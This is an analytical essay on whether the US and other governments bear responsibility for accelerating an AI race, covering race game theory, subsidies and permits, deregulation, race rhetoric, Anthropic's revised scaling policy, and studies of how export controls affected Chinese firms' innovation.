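# Government responsibility for AI races that policy has accelerated

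## What it means to hold a government responsible for an AI race

Governments affect how fast and how carefully companies develop artificial intelligence (AI). They fund research, write and repeal safety rules, buy AI systems, and decide who may buy the chips needed to build them. Some critics think that such policies have drawn companies and countries into a race, in which each takes more risk than it otherwise would because it fears that a rival will get ahead. If they are right, a government that contributed to the race may be responsible for it and may owe something to others as a result.

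The United States is the obvious case. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed export controls (rules that ban sales abroad or require a license for them) on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day he took office in January 2025. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to remove regulatory barriers, speed up the building of AI infrastructure and discourage US states from regulating AI. Its first line describes the country as racing for global dominance. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces these decisions and the companies that pressed for many of them.

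The claim that the United States owes other countries something because its policies sped up AI development is too vague to judge, because it leaves five things unspecified.

1. The act. Which policy, and from which year? An omission can count too, such as never passing a safety law.
2. The effect. What changed, compared with what would have happened without the policy (the counterfactual)?
3. The people harmed or endangered.
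4. The ground of the duty. A government might owe something because it did wrong, because it profited, because it broke a law, or only because it is best placed to help.
5. The remedy. This could be money, safety research, a new law or an end to the policy.

One charge against the United States might be that its chip controls made Beijing stop trusting Washington. That would endanger everyone who stood to gain from the two countries working together on safety. The ground for blame might be that the United States sought an advantage at their expense, and the remedy might be to loosen the controls. Another charge might be that the deregulation of 2025 led American companies to test their models less before release. That would endanger anyone exposed to those models. The ground would be carelessness, and the remedy would be a law on testing. Evidence for the first charge does not support the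 second. The remedies can also conflict, since someone who worries about American haste may not want to sell China the chips to match it.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, outlines a fuller claim, with an omission (failing to regulate AI), a ground (the duty of states to protect the right to life) and a remedy (holding those at fault to account and compensating victims). It also concedes that this may be beside the point if an AI system has ended humanity. Holding a state responsible for an AI race would also require showing that its failure to regulate changed how others behaved.

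Few authors have argued all five parts for AI. Work on AI mostly concerns the act and its effect. A reader has to draw on moral philosophy, climate law and the history of nuclear weapons for the ground and the remedy, and check whether each comparison holds.

### How a race traps both sides

In a hypothetical example, two countries can each develop AI carefully or fast. Each country gets a made-up score for each outcome, and higher scores are better for that country.

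| What the two countries do | If racing alone pays | If racing alone is too dangerous to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3 each | 3 each |
| One fast, one careful | 4 for the fast one, 0 for the careful one | 2 for the fast one, 0 for the careful one |
| Both fast | 1 each | 1 each |

In both columns of scores, the countries would rather both be careful than both be fast. The "racing alone pays" column is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival is careful, a country scores 4 by going fast instead of 3, and if the rival is fast, it scores 1 instead of 0. Each country therefore goes fast whatever it expects the other to do, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

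Game theorists call a race a trust dilemma when racing alone is so dangerous that a country does better to be careful if its rival is careful too. Suppose a country's payoff is 3 if both are careful, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. If *p* is the chance that the rival is careful, care is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so care is the better choice when *p* is above one half. The country has reason to race only if it fears that its rival will. If *p* falls from 60% to 40%, a careful country should start racing, even though the technology has not changed.

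Researchers differ on whether the AI race is a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is a trust dilemma, because the dangers are so great that each side does best if both hold back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, shows how two countries can keep racing because neither can slow down alone without losing out, though both would gain by slowing together. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), either situation can arise, depending largely on how much governments fear losing control of the system compared with losing the race.

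This difference affects how much responsibility a president bears for announcing a race. The announcement changes little in a prisoner's dilemma, since both sides would have raced anyway, but in a trust dilemma it may itself lower *p*.

Companies can fall into the same trap without a government's help. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Miles Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a written policy under which they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. He also notes that outside testers now typically get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He grants that some of the change comes from more practised testing. Still, this is decent evidence that frontier developers, the companies building the most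 capable models of their time, feel competitive pressure.

### Starting a race, speeding it up, making it more dangerous

A government can start a race, speed it up or make it more dangerous, and it can do any of these without the others. A declaration of rivalry might start a race where there was none. A subsidy might help companies finish a product they were already building a year earlier. The repeal of a testing rule might make a product more dangerous without changing its release date.

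Washington can be blamed for starting a race with China only if there is one, and there may not be one yet. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see no clear sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They note that Washington has been inconsistent too, repeatedly loosening its controls on chips. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), calls the story of a US-China race largely a fiction. He sees the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) as mostly one among American companies. According to Transformer, China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI, and Beijing has made no concerted move to pool computing power for it.

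These sources are less independent than their number suggests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already denied in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a race to AGI was under way, and they wrote the 2026 paper with one other co-author. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article. There is also evidence on the other side. China's State Council announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American alarm dates from that announcement. Roussel and colleagues report that Alibaba's chief executive has published a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion, though this is a company's plan rather than a state programme.

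On balance, Beijing's published policy supports those who doubt that China is racing, but this doesn't absolve the US government. Rendall and colleagues think that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. The United States would then be responsible for making a race more likely, but not yet for any resulting harm.

A faster race is not always more dangerous. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection with Brundage, argues that the worst period is the long one before AGI arrives, when states can't tell what their rivals have and may miscalculate. She argues that a faster and more open race would shorten this period. Her argument assumes that governments can watch each other's progress, through signs such as published test results or the amount of computing power in use. This is a strong assumption, because races tend to make people secretive. But she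 does show that anyone who proves a policy sped up the race must separately prove that it made things worse.

### Whether "arms race" is the right name

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that competition over AI is not an arms race, although newspapers and politicians often call it one. He says AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, rather than a weapon. He also applies the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which two states are in an arms race when their rivalry makes both increase military spending at an abnormal rate. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10%, sometimes as high as 25%. Scharre cites an estimate that American military research on AI received $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of the defence budget, and concludes that this is far too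 little to qualify.

Scharre's figures are old. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year, though this count is evidently narrower than Scharre's. Wallace's test concerns a country's whole military budget, so growth in one small line of it doesn't count, even at a rate that would otherwise seem to pass. American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, but that spending isn't military. Scharre's objection therefore still stands on the definition he chose.

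Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", which means that steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. He warns that militaries that fear falling behind may skip tests, and gives an example from before AI. Under schedule pressure, the developers of the V-22 Osprey aircraft ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. He advises governments not to talk of an AI arms race, because the talk can encourage such shortcuts.

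That advice matters here because it makes using the label one of the acts for which a government can be held responsible. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American politicians use the arms-race story to hold off regulation at home, and that the story has helped reduce international agreements to toothless statements of principle. One of its examples is Senator Ted Cruz, who argued when announcing a hearing in 2025 that America should beat China by innovating faster, not by burdening developers with European-style rules.

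### Four senses of "responsible"

This section distinguishes four kinds of responsibility, drawn from moral and legal philosophy rather than work on AI. An actor is causally responsible for an outcome if it was one of the causes. It is to blame if it acted wrongly and could have been expected to do better. It has remedial responsibility if it has a duty to put the situation right, whether or not it is to blame. It is legally liable if the law attaches a consequence, such as compensation, to what it did.

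Suppose a government pays for a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses. The laboratory takes every precaution, but a seal with a hidden defect fails and a virus causes an outbreak in a neighboring country. No treaty covers such accidents. The government helped cause the outbreak, but it is neither to blame nor liable.

In other versions of this case, a government can be responsible in one sense but not another. If a distant country holds the only stock of vaccine, it plausibly has a duty to send some, even though it did not cause the escape. If inspectors knew that the seal was cracked and ignored it, the government is to blame even if, by luck, the virus never got out. If a treaty makes states pay for any escape, however careful they were, the government is liable even when it is not at fault.

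A government that paid for university research on chips decades ago may be among the causes of today's AI race, but it would be silly to blame it for that. A government that gambled on superintelligence can deserve blame for the gamble even if it turns out well. Proving that Washington sped up AI development therefore establishes only causal responsibility.

### Who "the government" is

Because officials leave office, it is fair to ask who bears responsibility for a government's policies. The Biden administration wrote the export controls on chips, for example, and the Trump administration has loosened them.

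Holding a government responsible for an AI race usually means holding the state responsible. Political theorists who think an organisation can bear duties of its own require it to have an identity that outlasts its current members and a way of reaching decisions that may differ from what any one member wanted. It must also be able to carry out those decisions, review them and change them. Most states meet these conditions. For example, no official could impose an export control as a private person, and the control stays in force after the official who signed it leaves office. A new administration can reverse a policy, although this does not undo the effects the policy has already had. This ability to revise decisions is part of what makes the state answerable for them.

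An obvious objection to holding a state responsible is that it feels nothing and has little money except what it raises from its people. If it pays, the money comes from taxpayers, many of whom voted against the policy or were too young to vote.

Taxpayers can bear the cost of a government's policy without being to blame for it. They already pay interest on debts that earlier parliaments ran up, without being considered wrongdoers. They pay because they belong to a continuing political community and also inherit its roads, courts and alliances. The AI policies in question are also recent, mostly dating from 2022 onwards, so most of today's American taxpayers were adults when their government adopted them.

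The reply is weakest where people cannot vote a government out, and it supports sharing a bearable cost much better than a ruinous one. It also matters less if the remedy isn't money, since a law on testing, for example, would first burden the companies that build the models.

A reader can judge the claim by taking the remaining questions in order. Did funding, looser rules and talk of a race speed up the developers, and did export controls slow the rival or push it to go faster? How much danger did that add? Why would adding danger create a duty, and how large would that duty be? Which of the government's defences hold? The last three topics are the law, what governments paid in earlier cases, and the remedy that would fit now.

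## Checking whether funding, looser rules and race talk sped up AI developers

Governments that want faster AI development usually say so publicly, so their intent is easy to prove. Proving that a policy sped up developers is much harder, because a critic has to show that they released models earlier, or tested them less, than they would have without it. The critic needs to explain how the policy could have influenced developers and give some evidence that it did.

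### Money, land and electricity

In July 2022 the US Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which set aside $39 billion to help companies build chip factories in the United States. The Act has probably done little to speed up AI so far, because factories take years to build and the chips used for today's American models came mostly from Taiwan. More factories should eventually mean more chips for AI.

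The government also buys AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies are to develop AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, for military work. CDAO wanted the armed forces to adopt AI faster, which is different from wanting the companies to invent it faster. A reliable customer helps a company raise money, but the four contracts together are worth at most $800 million.

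Permits may matter more than either, because developers need data centres, and data centres need land, power lines and permission to build. In July 2025 Trump signed *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), an executive order telling agencies to lighten environmental reviews for AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and for the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that serve them. He also told agencies to offer federal land, and the Commerce Department to organise financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. Agencies are to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not by itself require an environmental review.

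This plausibly saves months on projects held up by permits. But Trump's order replaced one that Biden had signed six days before leaving office, which also aimed to get AI data centres built on federal land. The two presidents differed more over conditions, such as clean energy, than over the goal. Critics should therefore compare Trump's order with Biden's rather than with no policy, which makes its likely effect smaller. A good estimate would compare building times for projects that used the order with those for similar projects that didn't. It is early for that, since large data centres take years to finish.

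In the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump compared the mission to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He told the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models into one platform for researchers, and to try to have it working on at least one scientific problem within 270 days. The department said in *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) that the mission would double the productivity of American research.

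The order's contents are more modest. It specifies no amount of funding, depends on money that Congress has to approve, and mostly concerns using AI in fields such as fusion and biotechnology. That could speed up science a great deal without helping OpenAI develop models faster. Developers might still benefit, because the order encourages partnerships that give companies access to federal data and laboratories, and lists semiconductors among its research priorities. Either benefit would take time to affect new models.

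China has also promoted AI through government targets and investment funds. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed for world leadership by 2030 and set a target of more than 1 trillion yuan a year for the core AI industry. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set a target of more than 70% adoption for AI agents and devices by 2027. A third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), began in 2024, and a 60 billion yuan AI fund followed in 2025.

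The law professor Gilad Abiri reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that Chinese developers narrowed the American lead in AI performance from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This doesn't show that state money helped them catch up. A hedge fund paid for DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models caused the most alarm in Washington in early 2025.

Europe also promoted AI investment. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes a €20 billion European Commission initiative to build "gigafactories" that would hold 100,000 advanced chips for training very large models. It also reports that in February 2025 President Macron announced about €110 billion for French AI, pledged by investors rather than drawn from the French budget.

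All of this is small compared with what companies spend. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after the companies' first-quarter results.

| Public programme | Sum | Compared with $725 billion |
|---|---|---|
| US chip factory grants | $39 billion | about 5% |
| Pentagon contracts with four developers | up to $800 million | about 0.1% |
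| China's third chip fund | about $47 billion | about 7% |
| European gigafactories | €20 billion | about 3% |

The public sums cover several years and the $725 billion covers one, so these percentages overstate the public share. Some of the private money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, which has the opposite effect. Neither correction changes the conclusion that governments are not paying for most of the build-out.

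Governments can speed up AI development even when they provide little of the money. Suppose a company has $10 billion ready for a data centre but must wait two years for a transmission line. A permit that halves the wait costs the government almost nothing and brings the whole data centre forward by a year. Suppose the government gives $1 billion to another company that would have built its data centre anyway. The grant only changes who pays. Comparing public with private spending would make the grant look important and the permit look trivial, even though only the permit sped up construction.

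AI budgets also leave out tax breaks. In July 2025 Congress let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it, which is worth a lot to companies buying billions of dollars' worth of chips. Private spending may also depend on what investors expect from the government. AI Now argues that talk of an AI arms race has helped make American AI companies look too strategically important to fail. If investors see the companies that way, they will lend more freely, though AI Now does not show how much more.

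### Looser rules

Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, made developers tell the government when they were training a very large model and share the results of their safety tests. It gave officials no power to stop a release. Trump's replacement order declared a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The main burden lifted from frontier developers was paperwork, though the House Republican Policy Committee describes the change as removing burdensome requirements. Revoking the order left the government knowing less about new models, but probably did not bring any of them out sooner.

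The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was a statement of intent, so its effect depends on what agencies and Congress did next. The plan was meant to discourage state AI laws, but they have had little success in doing so.

The House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). In December 2025 Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws it called onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. By June two House members had a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In July the Federal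 Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state ones.

None of these had become a statute by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, one of the House bill's two sponsors, then proposed changing it so that stricter state laws would survive. Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, but in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think it is unclear what the party will do about AI.

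Colorado is the best example of a state that backed down. In May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued, it replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns against federal attempts to override state laws, complains that the new version drops important testing requirements. But the Colorado law was mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so we can learn little from it about how carefully OpenAI or Google tests a frontier model.

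California and New York went ahead with laws that require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Federal policy has been mixed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed a June 2026 order by Trump as a small step towards more government oversight.

A European Union law that took effect in July 2026 postponed duties on "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. These duties mostly concern uses of AI in areas such as employment and credit. The delay doesn't change the EU's separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. It therefore helps companies that use AI for purposes such as scoring loan applications far more than it helps developers that want to skip safety tests.

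Abiri thinks that good rules often help innovation, because companies know what is expected of them and investors prefer clear rules. If he is right, repealing such rules should not make developers faster, which is a problem for the claim that deregulation sped up the race. A better criticism of repeal is that it might make developers' products more dangerous.

Congress's failure to pass a comprehensive AI law may matter more than what Trump repealed. Keith (2026) notes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the United States still had no such federal law in December 2026. Congress passed none under Biden either. Amodei's explanation is that until recently AI looked to most policymakers like a new consumer app, so a hands-off approach seemed sensible. If he is right, Congress failed to act at least as much because it lacked foresight as because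 of rivalry with China.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's case is a rare test of whether policy affects safety conduct, because the company weakened a safety commitment and publicly explained why. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it not to train or release models without adequate safeguards against their dangers. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge to pause and gave three reasons (Anthropic, 2026).

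One reason was that Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Another reason was that Anthropic couldn't meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND had said that the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic also blamed "an anti-regulatory political climate".

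Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if one company pauses while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet. It still promises to delay a highly capable model, but only if it has a significant lead, or if every relevant competitor has strong safeguards that Anthropic has not yet matched.

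The company cites government directly in its explanation, and indirectly when it cites competitors, since a law that bound every developer would remove much of that worry. This is decent evidence that weak regulation affected a real safety commitment, but the company was explaining why it broke an awkward promise, and the political climate is a convenient thing to blame.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, gives the climate a smaller role. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says he had pushed for the change for about a year, mainly to fix design flaws in the old policy. Staff felt pressure, he writes, to conclude that models were below the danger thresholds, because crossing one could force a ruinous pause. He denies that the company had only just realised that adequate regulation was unlikely. He also says he never thought a responsible company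 would be wise to pause alone, since some rivals close behind would treat the pause as an opportunity. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive similarly told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

If Biden's 2023 order had stayed in force, Anthropic would probably still have dropped its pledge. The order required reports but not pauses, so the company would have faced the same inconclusive tests, unreachable security standard and rivals. If Congress had required every frontier developer to meet the same safeguards before releasing a model, Anthropic would have had much less reason to drop the pledge, and the pledge itself would have mattered less. The episode is therefore a much stronger reason to criticize Congress for not passing such a law than to criticize Trump for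 revoking the order.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, though, it thinks honesty about constraints is better than a promise that a company won't keep.

### Talk of a race

Trump's Genesis order describes the United States as being in a race for "global technology dominance" and lists his earlier policies as steps to win it. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

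Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh give the classic warning about race talk in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argue that it can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make it harder for countries to cooperate. Even if no race has begun, they argue, such talk can have these effects by helping to start one. This is the danger in the trust dilemma described earlier.

The AI Now Institute argues that since the mid-2010s, people with ties to the industry have been the main users of the arms-race story, mostly to resist regulation at home. Its examples are a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability, all of which opponents said would help China. AI Now says the story has more recently also been used to justify subsidies and export controls. Abiri agrees, and traces how companies and officials repeat the story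 to each other. OpenAI told the US government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

None of these authors measures the effect. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh reason about incentives, while AI Now and Abiri collect statements and infer their influence from the policies that followed. That method can't distinguish politicians who were persuaded by the race story from those who already opposed regulation and found the story useful. Researchers could get better evidence by interviewing the people who decide when to release models, or by showing legislators the same bill with and without a warning about China.

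The Senate vote of July 2025 was a clear test of the race argument in Congress, and the argument failed badly. Supporters of the ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that America would lose to China without it, but only one senator out of a hundred voted their way. This is evidence against the view that race talk is powerful. Race talk may work better for keeping a bill off the agenda than for passing one, but that is hard to check because a bill that never reaches a vote leaves little evidence.

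It also matters who started the race talk. If officials were repeating what companies had told them, officials are unlikely to be the source of the companies' fear of China. But they may have made the race talk more credible, especially to the Chinese government, which has good reason to care more about an executive order than about a letter from OpenAI.

### Whether companies would have raced anyway

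The main rival explanation is that ChatGPT started the race. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and it quickly became clear that a chatbot could attract an enormous number of users. Microsoft and Google could each see that the other was a threat without a president telling them so. Within about three months, Microsoft had announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI and Google had announced a competing chatbot, Bard.

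The timing strongly favours the commercial explanation for how the race among American companies began. The revocation of Biden's order, the Action Plan, the permitting order and the Genesis Mission all date from 2025, when that race was more than two years old. The CHIPS Act came about four months before ChatGPT, but its factory grants are an implausible reason for Google to have rushed out a chatbot. Brundage's observation that outside testers now get less time with new models also fits the commercial explanation, since his comparison begins around 2023, when the White House was asking for more testing.

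Commercial competition doesn't rule out government responsibility, because a permit or a tax break can speed up a race that the government didn't start. Competition is also an ordinary reason to regulate. Airlines compete fiercely, but they can't gain an advantage by skipping inspections because the law requires every airline to do them. If AI companies cut testing to keep up with each other, they can do so partly because Congress hasn't set a common standard.

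### Grading the three policies

The grades below cover US domestic policy, where the evidence is best. Chinese and European programmes fit the first row, but there is less evidence that they changed anything.

| Policy | Started the race | Sped it up | Made it more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and permits | Very unlikely | Likely, though by little so far | Unproven |
| Looser rules | Very unlikely | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence, mostly for the failure to legislate |
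| Race talk | Unlikely among companies, possible between states | Plausible but unmeasured | Plausible but unmeasured |

The grade for money and permits is most likely to rise. The data centres that benefit from the 2025 orders will mostly open over the next few years, and building them a year sooner will matter a great deal if power is what limits developers by then. The grade for looser rules would rise if a federal law overrode state safety laws without replacing them. Race talk gets a low grade mainly because the evidence is poor, so a good study could raise or lower it.

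## Checking whether export controls slowed or sped up the rival

Export controls mainly affect the rival, whereas funding, looser rules and talk of a race mainly affect companies at home. The US government imposed the controls to slow China down, but critics say they sped it up by giving Chinese companies a reason to build what they could no longer buy. The controls could have done both, by slowing the Chinese companies that train AI models while helping the ones that make chips.

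### What Washington restricted, and when

The first Trump administration's export controls mostly targeted individual companies. It put Huawei and others on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply with controlled goods. In 2020 it extended the restrictions on Huawei to foreign factories that used American technology to make the company's chips. The October 2022 rules were much broader, covering advanced chips for buyers anywhere in China. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) traces the sequence up to September 2025.

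| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licenses for advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and for equipment to make advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Tightened the limits to catch the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall just below them |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more chipmaking equipment, and put 140 more Chinese organisations on the Entity List |
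| January 2025 | Announced limits on the computing power that most other countries could import, partly to stop China from using it there; the Trump administration later withdrew them |
| Spring 2025 | Required a license for the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China |
| August 2025 | Approved H20 sales on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds |
| January 2026 | Began to consider licenses for H200-class chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them |

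The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, so the January 2026 rule loosened the controls. But it didn't settle the policy, and according to the issue brief *Export Controls Beyond Security*, the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi Jinping offered little clarity about chip controls.

Officials said they wanted to stop China from getting advanced chips or learning to make them, especially for military use, and to preserve the American lead in AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, they also wanted to slow China's effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry. If the controls sped up that effort, they failed at one of their purposes.

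In 2014, long before the export controls, Beijing adopted a policy of building a world-leading chip industry by 2030, in every part of the supply chain. The controls therefore can't have given China the idea. A critic can still argue that they made Beijing spend more, or made Chinese companies buy Chinese chips they would otherwise have avoided.

### Comparing companies that lost access with companies that kept it

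Chinese companies were already filing more patents almost every year, so a rise after a new American rule is weak evidence that the rule caused it. Most researchers therefore use a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much the affected companies changed and subtract how much similar unaffected companies changed over the same years.

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Average patents per company per year | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
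|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that lost access to American goods | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Similar companies that kept access | 8 | 11 | +3 |

Companies affected by the rule filed six more patents a year, while unaffected companies filed three more. The rule's estimated effect under this method is therefore the difference, three additional patents a year.

Comparing affected companies with unaffected ones works only if both groups would have grown by the same amount without the rule, an assumption known as parallel trends. The US government doesn't choose its targets at random, and it may target companies that are about to grow quickly. If the affected companies added six patents but would have added five anyway, the rule caused only one. Researchers can check whether the groups grew by similar amounts before the rule, or match each affected company with an unaffected one that had a similar history.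 Neither step proves that the groups would have kept growing by similar amounts without the rule.

The method also can't detect an effect that both groups share. Suppose the rule frightened every Chinese company, including those that kept access, into filing two extra patents a year. Subtracting one group's result from the other's would remove those two patents from the estimate, even though the rule caused them. This gap is serious because critics say the controls changed the whole country's plans.

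### The 2007 rule

The best evidence for the critics comes from *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which studied the 2007 "China Military Catch-All Rule". The rule restricted American sales of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories. After a public consultation and a review, officials dropped 18 and restricted the other 59.

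The researchers compared Chinese firms that had imported restricted products with firms that had imported only products dropped from the draft. The comparison is useful because American officials had thought both sets of products sensitive enough to put in the draft. The data cover about 10,000 firms from 2000 to 2013.

Compared with the other firms, the affected ones cut their imports of restricted products from the United States by about 90% in value. Purchases from other countries didn't make up the loss. The affected firms also increased their research and development spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Patents on subjects unrelated to the restricted products rose by about as much, so the firms weren't only developing substitutes for those products.

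Chinese suppliers of the restricted products reacted too. Their patents related to those products rose by 361%, but from a very low base, going from roughly two a year per hundred suppliers to about nine. Their total patents and R&D spending showed no clear increase.

These findings warrant caution. Officials dropped products partly because they had less military use or because China could buy them elsewhere, so the two groups of firms weren't identical. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a very similar one, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant, so chance could explain it. The supplier result also depends on invoices that begin only in 2014, so the researchers had to assume that a firm's suppliers in 2014 had also supplied it before 2007.

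Readers who rely on summaries may get the wrong result. A Harvard listing of the paper by Liu and colleagues says that export controls had "significant deterrent effects on innovation", but the paper's tables show a rise in innovation, as does the abstract published with the Centre for Economic Policy Research. *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen, 2026) also describes a rise, and Jaya Wen co-wrote the paper with Liu and colleagues.

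### Companies on the Entity List

The Entity List is harsher than the 2007 rule because it can cut a company off from a wide range of American goods and technology. The US government has also expanded the list, from fewer than 1,000 entries worldwide in 2019 to about 3,300 in March 2025, according to *Export Controls Beyond Security*.

Sanctioned companies seem to have patented less, at least at first. *Technological Decoupling*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), identified 182 sanctioned Chinese firms in a global patent database. Its main analysis compared firms sanctioned between 2013 and 2019 with unsanctioned firms in the same sector that had similar patent records. Sanctions reduced patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when patents were weighted by later citations, a rough measure of quality.

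The loss of American partners probably explains the decline in patents filed by sanctioned firms. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. Sanctioned firms without such partners filed, if anything, more patents than before.

Patents are an imperfect measure of invention here. A sanctioned company may sell less abroad and so have less reason to patent there, even if its engineers invent as much as before. The firms in the main analysis also came under sanctions before the chip controls of October 2022, so the study doesn't measure the effect of those controls.

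Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, looked at R&D spending instead, because companies can change it faster than they can produce patents. They studied manufacturing and information technology companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022, and matched sanctioned companies with others that had similar productivity, equipment, state ownership and subsidies. The sanctioned companies' R&D spending did not change significantly, while their government subsidies rose by about 23%.

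Hayakawa and Yang also explain how some earlier studies could have found a rise in research that wasn't there. Those studies measured R&D as a share of a company's assets. Suppose a company spends 6 million yuan on R&D and has assets of 100 million. If sanctions shrink its assets to 94 million, its R&D rises from 6% of assets to about 6.4%, even though its R&D spending hasn't changed. They found that assets fell by about 6%, but the fall was not significant when they used another version of the method.

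This result is weaker evidence against the critics than it looks. The study covers companies for only one year after the sanctions began, which is hardly long enough to redesign a product. The lack of a statistically significant effect also doesn't prove the effect was zero.

*The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reaches the opposite conclusion about much the same group of companies. It covers firms listed on mainland exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and uses a version of difference-in-differences suited to sanctions that begin at different times. Patent applications and R&D rose after sanctions, mostly among firms that faced stiff competition and high costs. Selection could explain these increases, though. Hayakawa and Yang found that Washington tends to sanction productive companies that already receive large subsidies, and such companies might have spent more on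 research anyway.

The sanctions hurt companies in other ways. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared sanctioned companies with unsanctioned ones between 2012 and 2024. On average, the sanctioned companies lost 58% of their revenue, 33% of their employees and 36% of their assets. Their solvency, or ability to pay their debts, didn't change significantly.

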